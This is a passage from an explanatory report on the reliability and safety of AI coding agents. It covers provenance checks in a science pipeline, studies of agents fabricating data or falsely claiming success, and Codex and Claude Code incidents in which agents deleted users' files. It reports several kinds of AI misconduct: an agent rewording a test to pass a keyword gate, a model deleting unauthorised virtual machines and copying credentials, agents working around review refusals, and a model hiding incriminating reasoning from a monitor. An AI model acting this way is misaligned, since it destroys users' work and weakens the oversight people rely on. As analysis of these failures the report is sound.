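| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as an arbitrary fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects that exploit known gaps in the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
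| All defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Changes with no planted defect | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The second model, which reviewed the changes, caught most of the defects, stopping 46 of the 47 that reached it. Among the wrong results, the gate caught only the four that came with a test able to expose them. The reviewing model also rejected 58% of the changes with no planted defect, usually because it found their tests inadequate. Rejecting changes at random at that rate would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects, far fewer than the model did.

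The score may still overstate how well reviewing models catch errors, because eleven of the planted errors came from objections that such models had raised in earlier sessions and were therefore of a kind they can notice. The choice of model also matters. The weakest of the eight that Zhou compared caught 31 of the 47.

### From a probability back to the telescope

In one analysis, the pipeline tested whether the polarization of six long observations had stayed constant. For the black hole system Swift J1727.8–1613, one observation gave a p-value of 0.0079. If the polarization had been constant, measurements would have scattered this much only about 0.8% of the time. Zhou prints the brief for the tool and the log of its approval, so a reader can follow this number back:

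1. The p-value is an output of the function `ixpe_pa_pd_stability`, and the log gives the saved version of its code as `a6e427c5`.
2. The function measured how far 59 segments of the observation lay from their average. The total was 155.9, where chance alone would give about 116.
3. It read the segments from a table, `pcube_timeseg_03006001.csv`, which holds the polarization in each stretch of 5,000 seconds.
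4. An earlier step computed that table from the combined data of IXPE's three detectors, observation 03006001 in NASA's public archive.

Anyone who doubts the p-value can rerun any of these steps. But the trace alone isn't enough to decide whether the source really varied, and Zhou calls the variability marginal. The pipeline tested six observations, and the chance that at least one would look this unusual is 4.6%. The pipeline also detected no significant polarization in the one in question.

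The approval log for the same function also shows that an agent can get past a search for suspicious words by choosing other words. The lead had told the coder that "a test never generates data", but then wrote a test that creates two tables of hand-picked values, one steady and one variable. The gate rejected the test file for containing the word "synthetic". The coder reworded it, and the reviewing model approved it. This probably did not harm the result, since programmers often test code on invented inputs with a known answer.

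### Permission to fail

An agent that can't complete a task may report this to the scientist and stop. The prompts tell agents that they won't be penalised for this, because agents under pressure to finish sometimes invent what is missing.

Zhou based this rule on *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which gave seven models research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the data file had column headings but no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file. For three tasks with missing data, the researchers compared a prompt that forbade stopping or reporting failure with one that left this out, using 63 runs of each. Removing the ban reduced undisclosed fabrication from 13 runs to 2, but the agents still made up data in 35 runs, compared with 36 under the ban.

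Explicitly letting agents stop and flag a task for a person can have a larger effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so agents could pass only by cheating. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Softer wording alone may have no effect. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), some agents had to make a program's tests pass and others only had to report whether they passed. When the program could not be set up correctly, agents in both groups fabricated a component it needed in all 24 runs.

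The format of the report seems to matter too. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a tool call that had already failed and asked for a final answer. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of answers. An instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and a form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%. The test included only failed tool calls, so it can't show whether the form also makes agents doubt work that succeeded.

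Agents also need to be told when a tool call has failed. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), they almost never invented a value when a tool returned an error message. When the tool signalled success but withheld the data for lack of permission, they invented one in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the prompt. Zhou's reviewing model rejected a plotting tool for this kind of fault. The tool treated a missing file as an empty one and still reported success.

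Zhou did not run the pipeline without the sentence about penalties, so the sentence's effect is unknown. The validator may matter more. In one run, an analyst computed two values in the shell because no toolkit function could compute them. The lead left them out because the calculation lacked a background correction, and the final report listed both as not measured. The validator's rules would have excluded them even if the lead had included them.

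### Results on real observations

The pipeline's main test was to reproduce published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a well-known black hole system. All 14 quantities agreed with the published ones within three standard errors, the usual allowance for chance. But all ten that describe the strength of the polarization were lower than the published values. For May 2022, the pipeline measured 3.37%, compared with the published 4.01%. The pipeline reported the pattern but did not find its cause. Another paper that Zhou co-wrote traced it to how the analysis weights individual X-ray detections.

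Zhou repeated the request three times with the usual models and three times with weaker ones in some of the main roles. The runs with the usual models recovered 8, 14 and 14 quantities, and the runs with weaker models recovered 12 each time. The reports listed the rest as not measured. Each run cost between $38 and $121. All six runs gave the same low polarization, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the problem, which was found by comparing the polarization with an outside result.

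People still had plenty to do. During a 12-hour, $377 search for time lags across 45 observations, the lead contacted the scientist 11 times, mostly about the design of new tools. A person has to choose the question, decide which tools to trust and take responsibility for the conclusions. Zhou has not yet measured how long a person takes to verify a tool or how often later analyses reuse one, and the case for a toolkit depends on both.

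### What provenance cannot prove

Provenance records can show which code and data produced a number, but not whether the code was correct. A human-written function in the toolkit ignored one of IXPE's three detectors and combined uncertainties incorrectly, yet numbers from it would have had complete provenance records. A person reported the problem, and the coding agent fixed it.

A good record also does not mean that the analysis suited the question. The pipeline compared polarization with the "hardness" of the X-rays, meaning the share at high energies, and found a very strong correlation of 0.947 across 24 observations. Two of these observations were of a source whose low-energy X-rays are heavily absorbed on the way to Earth, which makes it look harder than it is. The pipeline did not correct for this or detect the problem. The correlation also held within two individual sources, which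 is better evidence.

A number can also come from the right file and describe the wrong thing. The validator checks only that the number appears somewhere in the cited output. If one output held the Cygnus X-1 results for both May and June, a report that swapped 3.37% and 3.73% would pass. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of mistake is common. The study labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by other research agents, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A check that looked for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. Zhou's rule should accept fewer, because the report has to name the output.

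Sentences without numbers get no such check. In the search for time lags, the reviewer agent incorrectly wrote that a 1988 paper explained an oddity in the results. Ordinary records also leave out why a model chose one method over another. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends saving the model's version, its exact input and the rule behind each decision.

### Doing this in an ordinary folder

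Few people could copy the whole system, which has 34,289 lines of Python, not counting the toolkit. The record-keeping is much easier to copy. The facilities manager from the earlier example could connect the forty energy audits as read-only, so the inputs don't change, and put the scripts and results under version control.

DataLad, a free program, can keep the log. If the agent types `datalad run` before a command, DataLad saves the command with the files it changed and can run it again later, according to DataLad's *Provenance capture*. It won't run the command if it finds unsaved changes. That matters because a saved version number is misleading if the script had unsaved edits when it ran. *From Code to Figure* (2026) solves this problem by storing the unsaved edits with the results.

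The manager should also ask for a list of the installed software and its versions. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without errors, and 879 gave the original result. Notebooks failed most often because software libraries were missing or would not load.

With the results in one file, a short script can do a simple version of the validator's check by looking up each of the report's numbers there. It would have flagged the outdated average of 143. However, the log would wrongly list `extract.py` as the source of all forty rows, including those from the four scanned audits. The values that the model transcribed by eye belong in a separate file, labeled as transcriptions.

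Some products now keep such records themselves. Brueckner and colleagues built a free research assistant that works in an ordinary folder. It logs each action by monitoring the agent, which has no tool for writing to the log. It marks a file as stale if the file has changed since the agent's notes cited it. It does not yet record the installed software. Anthropic's *Claude Science*, a desktop app, saves the code, commands and software versions behind each result. A second model can compare Claude's claims with that record but does not rerun the analysis.

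A home-made log is weaker in that an agent that can run shell commands in the folder can also change the log, the scripts and the version history there. The manager can guard against this by copying the history after each session to a place the agent can't write to. Even with the record protected, someone who understands heating has to decide whether a simple average across schools was the right thing to compute.

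## The home directories deleted by OpenAI's Codex in July 2026

In July 2026, several users said that Codex had deleted their files while running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. OpenAI investigated and confirmed that Codex had sometimes deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents, photographs, settings and usually most of their work.

### The complaints and OpenAI's first explanation

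OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Apparently the next day, Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, wrote on X that Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". His message has had 4.5 million views, according to a blog post collected by the AI Incident Database. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos said that Sol had deleted his production database, which holds a service's live data. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, adds a third user, Joey Kudish, who said that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched.

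On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when users ran Codex in full access mode, without the sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to point the `$HOME` setting to a temporary folder, but would make what he called "an honest mistake" and delete the real home directory.

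This explanation fits Shumer's account, because Sol was doing a clean-up task when his files disappeared. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* treats it as the cause of his loss, but Sottiaux's statement names no user. The explanation fits Lemos's account much less well. According to Vaughan, Sol had decided, without being asked, to run "destructive integration tests", which is a different error from confusing two folders. Sottiaux used the words "most commonly", which allow for other causes.

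According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, Lemos also said that no other model had ever done this to him. Other Codex users had already lost files. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a March 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, a student says they asked an earlier model to delete unnecessary files from a project, but it started deleting the whole C: drive and they lost 700 gigabytes.

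Sottiaux said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Neither OpenAI nor the press has given a rate per session. If one session in 100,000 deleted a home directory, someone who ran five sessions a day would have a 1.8% chance of losing theirs within a year. At one in a million, the chance would be 0.2%.

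### How cleaning up a temporary folder can delete the real one

When a program starts, it receives environment variables, which are named pieces of text. The `HOME` variable contains the location of the user's home directory, for example `/Users/maria` on a Mac. If a shell command contains `$HOME`, the shell replaces it with that location before running the command.

To protect the user's files, programmers sometimes point `HOME` to an empty temporary folder while they test a program. The program then saves its settings there and leaves the real ones alone. Deleting the temporary folder afterwards is the only dangerous step.

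Sottiaux did not explain exactly how the change to `HOME` went wrong. One common way is for the change to apply to a single command:

1. The agent runs `HOME=/tmp/test python extract.py`. For this command only, `HOME` contains `/tmp/test`, so the script uses the temporary folder.
2. The agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to delete the temporary folder. But this is a new command, and `HOME` again contains `/Users/maria`. The shell therefore runs `rm -rf /Users/maria`, which deletes the home directory.

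The second command would have been correct if the change had still been in effect. A reader can't tell from the command alone which folder it will delete, and the agent gets no error message because the deletion succeeds.

The users lost their files because the agent deleted the folder whose location the $HOME environment variable contained. Some press reports confused the variable with the folder. Techzine, for example, writes that the model "accidentally clears the $HOME environment variable", but that would erase only the text of the folder's location.

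### What full access mode had removed

In Codex's default mode, the sandbox would have stopped the agent from deleting anything in `/Users/maria` outside the permitted folders. The user could still have lost the working folder, since it usually lies inside the home directory and `rm -rf` skips files it can't delete and continues.

Full access mode removes this protection. Some users keep the sandbox but weaken it to avoid permission prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. With such a rule, a Python script could delete the home directory without the user ever turning on full access.

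Automatic review was meant to make full access less tempting. Before a command can run outside the sandbox, the reviewing model evaluates the user's request, the environment the command will run in and the harm it could do. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

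Sottiaux said automatic review checks for high-risk actions like these deletions and rejects them. It probably would have caught many of the deletions, but the reviewer has to identify which folder `$HOME` refers to. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, which included irreversible operations.

According to Vaughan, none of the reported deletions happened with either the sandbox or approvals switched on. A handful of social media complaints can't show how much safer those modes are, especially as nobody has published how many people use each. The sandbox's design is better evidence, because a working sandbox blocks this deletion whatever mistake the model makes.

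### The fixes in July and August

Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem within days. Version 0.144.5 of Codex, released on the day of his statement, recognised a wider range of dangerous deletion commands, according to Vaughan.

OpenAI made further fixes in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists new instructions for the model not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, stronger automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and additional safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it.

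Renascence also says OpenAI removed a way for full access mode to turn on unintentionally. If so, some of the affected users may never have chosen to run Codex without the sandbox. Both articles are short second-hand summaries, and neither says how many people were affected or explains how the change to `HOME` failed.

The instructions and the training only make the mistake less likely. Checking the target is more reliable, because the harness can replace `$HOME` with the actual path and detect that the command would delete the user's home directory. But this check, like a command filter, could miss a deletion inside a script.

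### The virtual machines that nobody had named

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* says that OpenAI's system card had already documented the behaviour. The card warned of destructive actions and gave an example from OpenAI's staff. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it turned to machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped running programs there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

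OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. In another example, Sol copied login credentials from hidden files to a second machine to keep a job running, without the user's authorisation. OpenAI's monitoring system rates such incidents from 0 to 4. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol take any. Level 3 covers serious actions such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took these more often than GPT-5.5, and instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse.

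The deletions of the virtual machines and the home directories were different failures. Sol had the names of the machines it was allowed to delete and chose others. In the home directory cases, according to OpenAI, it was trying to delete a temporary folder and got the location wrong. Even an agent that always followed its instructions could get a location wrong. The card's warning applies much better to Lemos's database, if Sol did run destructive tests that nobody had requested.

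### What the destructive-action test measures

OpenAI also had a test for destructive actions, which it introduced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* in February 2026. The company had noticed that Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered changes the user had made while the agent was working. For example, if a user corrected a paragraph in a document the agent was updating, the agent might restore its own older version.

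To make the model less likely to destroy users' work, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who repeatedly made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The test similarly places user changes and data in the agent's way and checks whether the agent overwrites them. One score measures only whether the data survived, and a combined score also measures whether the agent finished its task, because an agent could protect all the data by doing nothing.

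bayesiansapien (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, a set of personal notes on that model's launch, gives its avoidance score as 0.90, up from 0.86. According to OpenAI, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance and matched it on the combined measure. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

The comparison is a little unfair to Sol. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting even without those instructions. The new standard is more demanding, and thezvi welcomes the change. The test could not have given much warning of July's deletions, because it measures whether an agent respects a user's edits, and an agent with a perfect score could still get the value of `HOME` wrong.

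### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from a different test, in which agents worked in simulated workplace software, such as email, project management and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the items easy to confuse, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows the share of runs with an unwanted outcome. In half of the tests, the model received OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's products use this policy by default.

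| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, without the policy | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, with the policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Any unwanted outcome, without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
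| Any unwanted outcome, with the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did much better than the others without the policy. With the policy, none of the four models took a destructive action, including Sol, which had deleted home directories in July. OpenAI notes that scores for older models may come from later versions, so Sol may have benefited from the August training. The test also used simulated office applications, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle shell commands on a user's own computer.

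Two other tests are closer to the July cases. In the first, when automatic review had just refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In the second, when the agent met a warning such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes.

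OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with Sol and Astra. Astra's actions received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol's. Part of that drop might be an artefact of the monitoring system, which evaluates the model's written reasoning. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. However, Astra also did better in the tests of refusals and warnings, so the improvement is probably real.

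It may not extend to every GPT-6 model. In November 2026, a user called lasertiger filed a complaint with the Codex project about destructive behaviour by GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. In the complaint, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says the damage cost over $10,000. This is one person's account.

### Claude and other mistaken paths

Claude Code had deleted home directories before Codex did, also through path errors. In shell commands, `~` means the home directory. Docker describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~`. It later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell expanded `~` to the user's home directory. In another user's case, Claude Code tried to delete three project folders but added `~/` to the end of the list, according to a message from Claude quoted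 by Willison (2025).

Two cases in August 2026 involved Claude. In one, the agent reportedly mistook a user's profile directory, the Windows equivalent of a home directory, for a backup. In the other, a developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which normally means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things, so one changes a value the other depends on. The result was much like the confusion over `HOME`. Before the deletion, Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, which Tom's Hardware suggests may have contributed.

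In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that speed, the user had little chance to intervene. The agent reached the files through junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. A program that empties a folder item by item may pass through a junction and delete files elsewhere on the disk, even when the command names the right folder.

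Checking the target of a deletion, as Codex reportedly now does, would therefore help with some of these errors more than others:

| Error | Would checking the target first catch it? |
|---|---|
| `$HOME` or `~` stands for the real home directory | Yes, if the check replaces the symbol with the actual location |
| Two uses of one variable collide | Yes, if the check sees the final value and recognises the folder as important |
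| A junction leads out of the folder | Only if the check also looks for junctions inside the folder |
| The agent takes a real folder for a backup | Only if the check recognises the folder, because the path is correct |

The last error resembles the one that destroyed the Davidovs' photographs, when the agent mistook a full folder for an empty one. A list of protected locations could include every user's profile directory, but not every folder that somebody cares about.

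OpenAI has confirmed a cause for the Codex deletions, while the later Claude cases are based on users' reports. These incidents do not show that either product is more dangerous than the other, because nobody has published how many sessions each one ran or how many ended in a deletion.

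## A generated clean-up script that emptied a drive

In February 2026, a Windows user asked Codex for a short script to remove temporary Python folders, and the script emptied the user's F: drive. The folders, named `__pycache__`, hold compiled copies of programs that Python can recreate, so deleting them is normally harmless. According to Gizmochina, the user lost project files and Docker data and recovered only some of it from backups.

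July's home directory deletions began with a misread variable. This one began with a backslash.

### Who ran the script

All the reports are based on one Reddit post, but they disagree about who ran the script. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* says the developer ran the command, but also that giving Codex less access to the drive could have prevented some of the damage. TechRounder's *When Your AI Deletes Your Drive* says the agent ran it, in a mode with no approvals and no sandbox.

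TechRounder is a weak source, but its version is more likely. Codex's access would have made no difference if the developer had run the script by hand. ITdaily also reports that Codex immediately admitted a "destructive error", as an agent might after seeing the result of its own command. Still, the developer could have told Codex what had happened, so the question remains open.

If the agent ran the script, Codex's default sandbox would have blocked deletions outside the permitted folders. But if the developer ran it from an ordinary PowerShell window, no Codex setting would have applied, because the script would have had the developer's permissions.

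### How a folder's path became the root of the drive

Windows has two common shells, PowerShell and the older Command Prompt, whose program is called `cmd`. The February script was written for PowerShell but handed each deletion to `cmd`. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a June 2026 report on Cursor's forum, gives the exact text of a command that failed in a similar way. With one of the Python folders as its target, the command would read:

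`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"F:\project\__pycache__\""`

The command `rmdir` deletes a folder. The press accounts of the February case suggest that it went wrong like this:

1. The outer quotation marks are meant to enclose the whole command for `cmd`, and the inner ones enclose the path. The backslash before each inner mark is meant to show that the mark is part of the text. That is correct in many programming languages, including Python.
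2. PowerShell uses a different character for this purpose, the backtick, as Microsoft explains in its documentation. It therefore treats the backslash as ordinary text and the quotation mark after it as the end of the command.
3. The command that reaches `cmd` now begins `rmdir /s /q \`, with a lone backslash where the path should be.
4. In `rmdir`, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the current drive, whatever folder the user is in, according to Microsoft. If the current drive is F:, the command deletes everything it can on F:.

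The `/s` option includes all subfolders and files, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. Neither shell reported an error, because the damaged command was still valid. According to TechRounder, the script repeated the command for every folder on its list.

In *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, Herter (2026) partly blames Windows for letting such a small slip delete a whole drive without a further safety check. He recommends using only PowerShell's own commands, which handle paths more reliably.

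### The same mistake in other agents

Agents often have a reason for mixing the two shells. In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, a Cursor user describes an agent that first tries PowerShell's own deletion command, then falls back on `cmd` if that fails because a program is using one of the files.

Another Codex user reports in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* that an agent tried to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` and emptied almost the whole working folder. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, far longer than deleting a small folder should take.

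The June report from Cursor has the best evidence. The agent had moved a project to another drive and wanted to remove the empty folder left on the desktop. The user recovered the agent's records, which include a long list of "access denied" messages for files across the C: drive that deleting one empty folder could not have produced. The user had to reinstall Windows. Cursor's staff replied that the case matched a known problem on Windows.

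Cursor had asked for approval when the same agent used the built-in deletion tool, but not when it ran the shell command. A month later, another user reported in *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash* that a badly quoted `rmdir` had deleted the contents of their desktop. Auto-review was on, and the command ran without an approval prompt. The user later put the loss at 178 gigabytes.

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's descriptions of its shell tools to instruct the model not to pass deletions from one shell to another, and to check the full path before deleting a folder and its contents (iceweasel-oai, 2026, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands*). These are good rules, but the model can fail to follow them, as it can any other instruction.

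Cursor's staff recommend a stronger measure, a small program that blocks every shell command containing `rmdir /s` or a similar deletion. It would have stopped the commands in the Cursor cases but, like other command filters, would have missed the February deletion if the agent had first saved the script and then run it by name.

### Files that run later

A saved script, like `extract.py` in the energy audits example, runs outside the agent's sandbox if a person starts it later. The February script could have stayed in a folder for months and then emptied the drive the first time somebody ran it.

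The damage can also depend on where the script runs. On Windows, a lone backslash means the root of the current drive, so the script would empty the simulated disk if run in a virtual machine, but a real disk if run on the user's own computer.

People don't always start these files deliberately. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that ordinary actions can trigger several kinds of file that an agent is able to write:

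| File | What makes it run |
|---|---|
| Version-control hook, in `.git/hooks/` | Saving a version with Git, or uploading it |
| Build file, such as `Makefile` or `package.json` | Building the program or installing what it needs |
| Editor task, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the folder in the editor |
| Automation file, in `.github/workflows/` | Uploading the project to a server, which then runs the file |

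All of these have legitimate uses. If the facilities manager has put the energy audits folder under version control, the agent might add a hook that reruns `extract.py` whenever the manager saves a version. But the hook will run with the manager's permissions, even if the agent wrote it inside a sandbox. A planted instruction could lead an agent to write a harmful hook.

Docker advises users to review an agent's files as they would a stranger's changes, before they save a version, build the program or open the folder in an editor. The command `git diff` lists changes to most files but leaves out hooks, because Git keeps them in its own hidden folder. Docker tells users to list the contents of `.git/hooks/` separately.

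A file can run as a program even if nobody meant it to. *Data as Code* (2026) relays a complaint from a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August to inspect the logs of earlier sessions. Codex gave the Bash shell the name of a log file in place of a script, so Bash tried to run the log. The log began with OpenAI's instructions to the model, which included `rm -rf $HOME`, in backticks, as an example of a forbidden command. Bash runs text between backticks as a command, so it deleted the user's home directory.

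This is one user's account, but the mechanism is plausible. As in February, the shell interpreted a character differently from the program that wrote the text.

### Packages that do not exist

Many scripts need software packages written by other people. Python scripts usually get them from an online registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programs use one called npm. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. An installed package runs with the same permissions as the script that uses it, and some packages also run code during installation.

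Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. If an agent tries to install one, it normally gets an error and no harm follows. But an attacker can ask models for code, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. The next agent that invents the same name will install the attacker's package without an error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for models with downloadable weights. The models invented 205,474 different package names in all.

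Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, he checked the package names against the live registries.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
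| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

None of the five did better than the best model in the earlier study, which scored 3.59%. But DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, now does about as well as the commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini's figure in the last column is low partly because the model declined to answer, or returned no usable code, for almost a third of the questions.

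All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could affect users of several companies' products. More than half of these names differ from a real package's name by one character, which makes them hard to spot.

So far, few people seem to have exploited the invented names. Of the 2,282 names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and one of those packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers out. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed.

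Roughly one package mention in 2,000 would be an invented name that somebody registers within six months, assuming that names models invent often are registered at the same rate as names they invent rarely. The risk for a single script is therefore small, but it grows for a company whose agents install thousands of packages. An attacker could also raise it by registering the names that models invent most often.

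Churilov's models answered questions without looking anything up. An agent that searches the registry first should invent fewer package names, but finding a name there doesn't show that the package is safe, because an attacker may have registered it. The package's age and its publisher's identity are better evidence.

### Security flaws in code that works

A script can install only genuine packages, do exactly what the user asked and still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose the energy auditors send their reports as compressed archives and the manager's agent writes a script to unpack them. The script may handle every ordinary archive correctly, but an attacker can craft one whose file names point to locations outside the folder. If the script doesn't check the names, it will write those files elsewhere on the computer.

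In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents avoid flaws of this kind. They took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each, they removed the faulty code and asked an agent to rewrite it at three scales (the affected function, the whole file, and a larger part of the program), for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security.

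The agents could run and test their code, but they could not see the final tests. One set of these tests checked whether the program worked, and another attacked the running program to see whether the original weakness had come back.

The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack, at 25.1% of tasks, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Every agent wrote code that worked but failed the security test for at least 48% of the tasks. The best agent succeeded at all three scales for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

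These results suggest that an agent will not reliably add protection that the user forgot to request. They don't show that three quarters of all agent-written scripts are dangerous, because every task came from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. A script that adds up heating figures gives an attacker far fewer openings. The agents also had no internet access and only one attempt, and nobody reminded them about security.

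Earlier studies found similar problems. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tests. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program and letting a model write the code.) *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications already in public use. It found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them and rated about two thirds of the flaws as critical or high severity. Better prompts and harnesses reduced the risk, but agents often recognised a danger and delivered the insecure code anyway.

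A local script usually handles only its owner's files, so it is less exposed to attack than a public web application, which anyone on the internet can target. The risk rises when the script opens files from other people or when a colleague turns it into a small website for the office.

### Checks before running a script

The easiest check is to read the parts of the script that delete or install something. A user who can't program can still search the script for a few words and ask the agent to explain the lines around them.

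| Text to search for | What to check |
|---|---|
| `rm`, `rmdir`, `rd`, `del`, `Remove-Item`, `rmtree` | Which folder or file the script will delete |
| `cmd /c` in a PowerShell script | Whether the script passes a deletion to the other shell |
| `pip install`, `npm install` | Whether the package is the intended one, who published it and when |

Reading the script would probably not have revealed the February error, because the correct folder name was presumably there. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a forum user points out that a reader would have to interpret the path exactly as `cmd` does, and Cursor's staff agreed that the fault isn't visible at a glance. Even without working out the path, a reader who sees `cmd /c` next to a deletion has enough reason to ask for a version that uses `Remove-Item -LiteralPath`, the PowerShell command that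 OpenAI now recommends to its own model.

A search for these words will also miss a script that overwrites files without deleting them, and it won't show what is inside a package.

Running the script on a copy of the folder takes longer but shows what it does. Comparing the files before and after will expose a script that deletes too much inside the folder. During testing, Gizmochina suggests removing the options that force or silence a deletion. Without `/q`, `rmdir` asks for confirmation before it deletes a folder and its contents.

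A copy on the F: drive would not have saved the February user's files, though. The lone backslash pointed to the root of the drive, so the script would have deleted both the copy and the originals. A copy on another drive helps only if the script runs from that drive and contains no full paths to the original files. Working on a copy also doesn't stop packages from installing on the real computer.

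Running the script in a sandbox or virtual machine takes the most effort to set up, but it is the only one of these checks that would reliably have protected the rest of the drive from the February deletion. The test environment has to resemble the computer that will run the script. Claude Cowork's virtual machine uses Linux, which has no `cmd`, so the February script would have failed there with an error and could still have emptied a Windows drive later.

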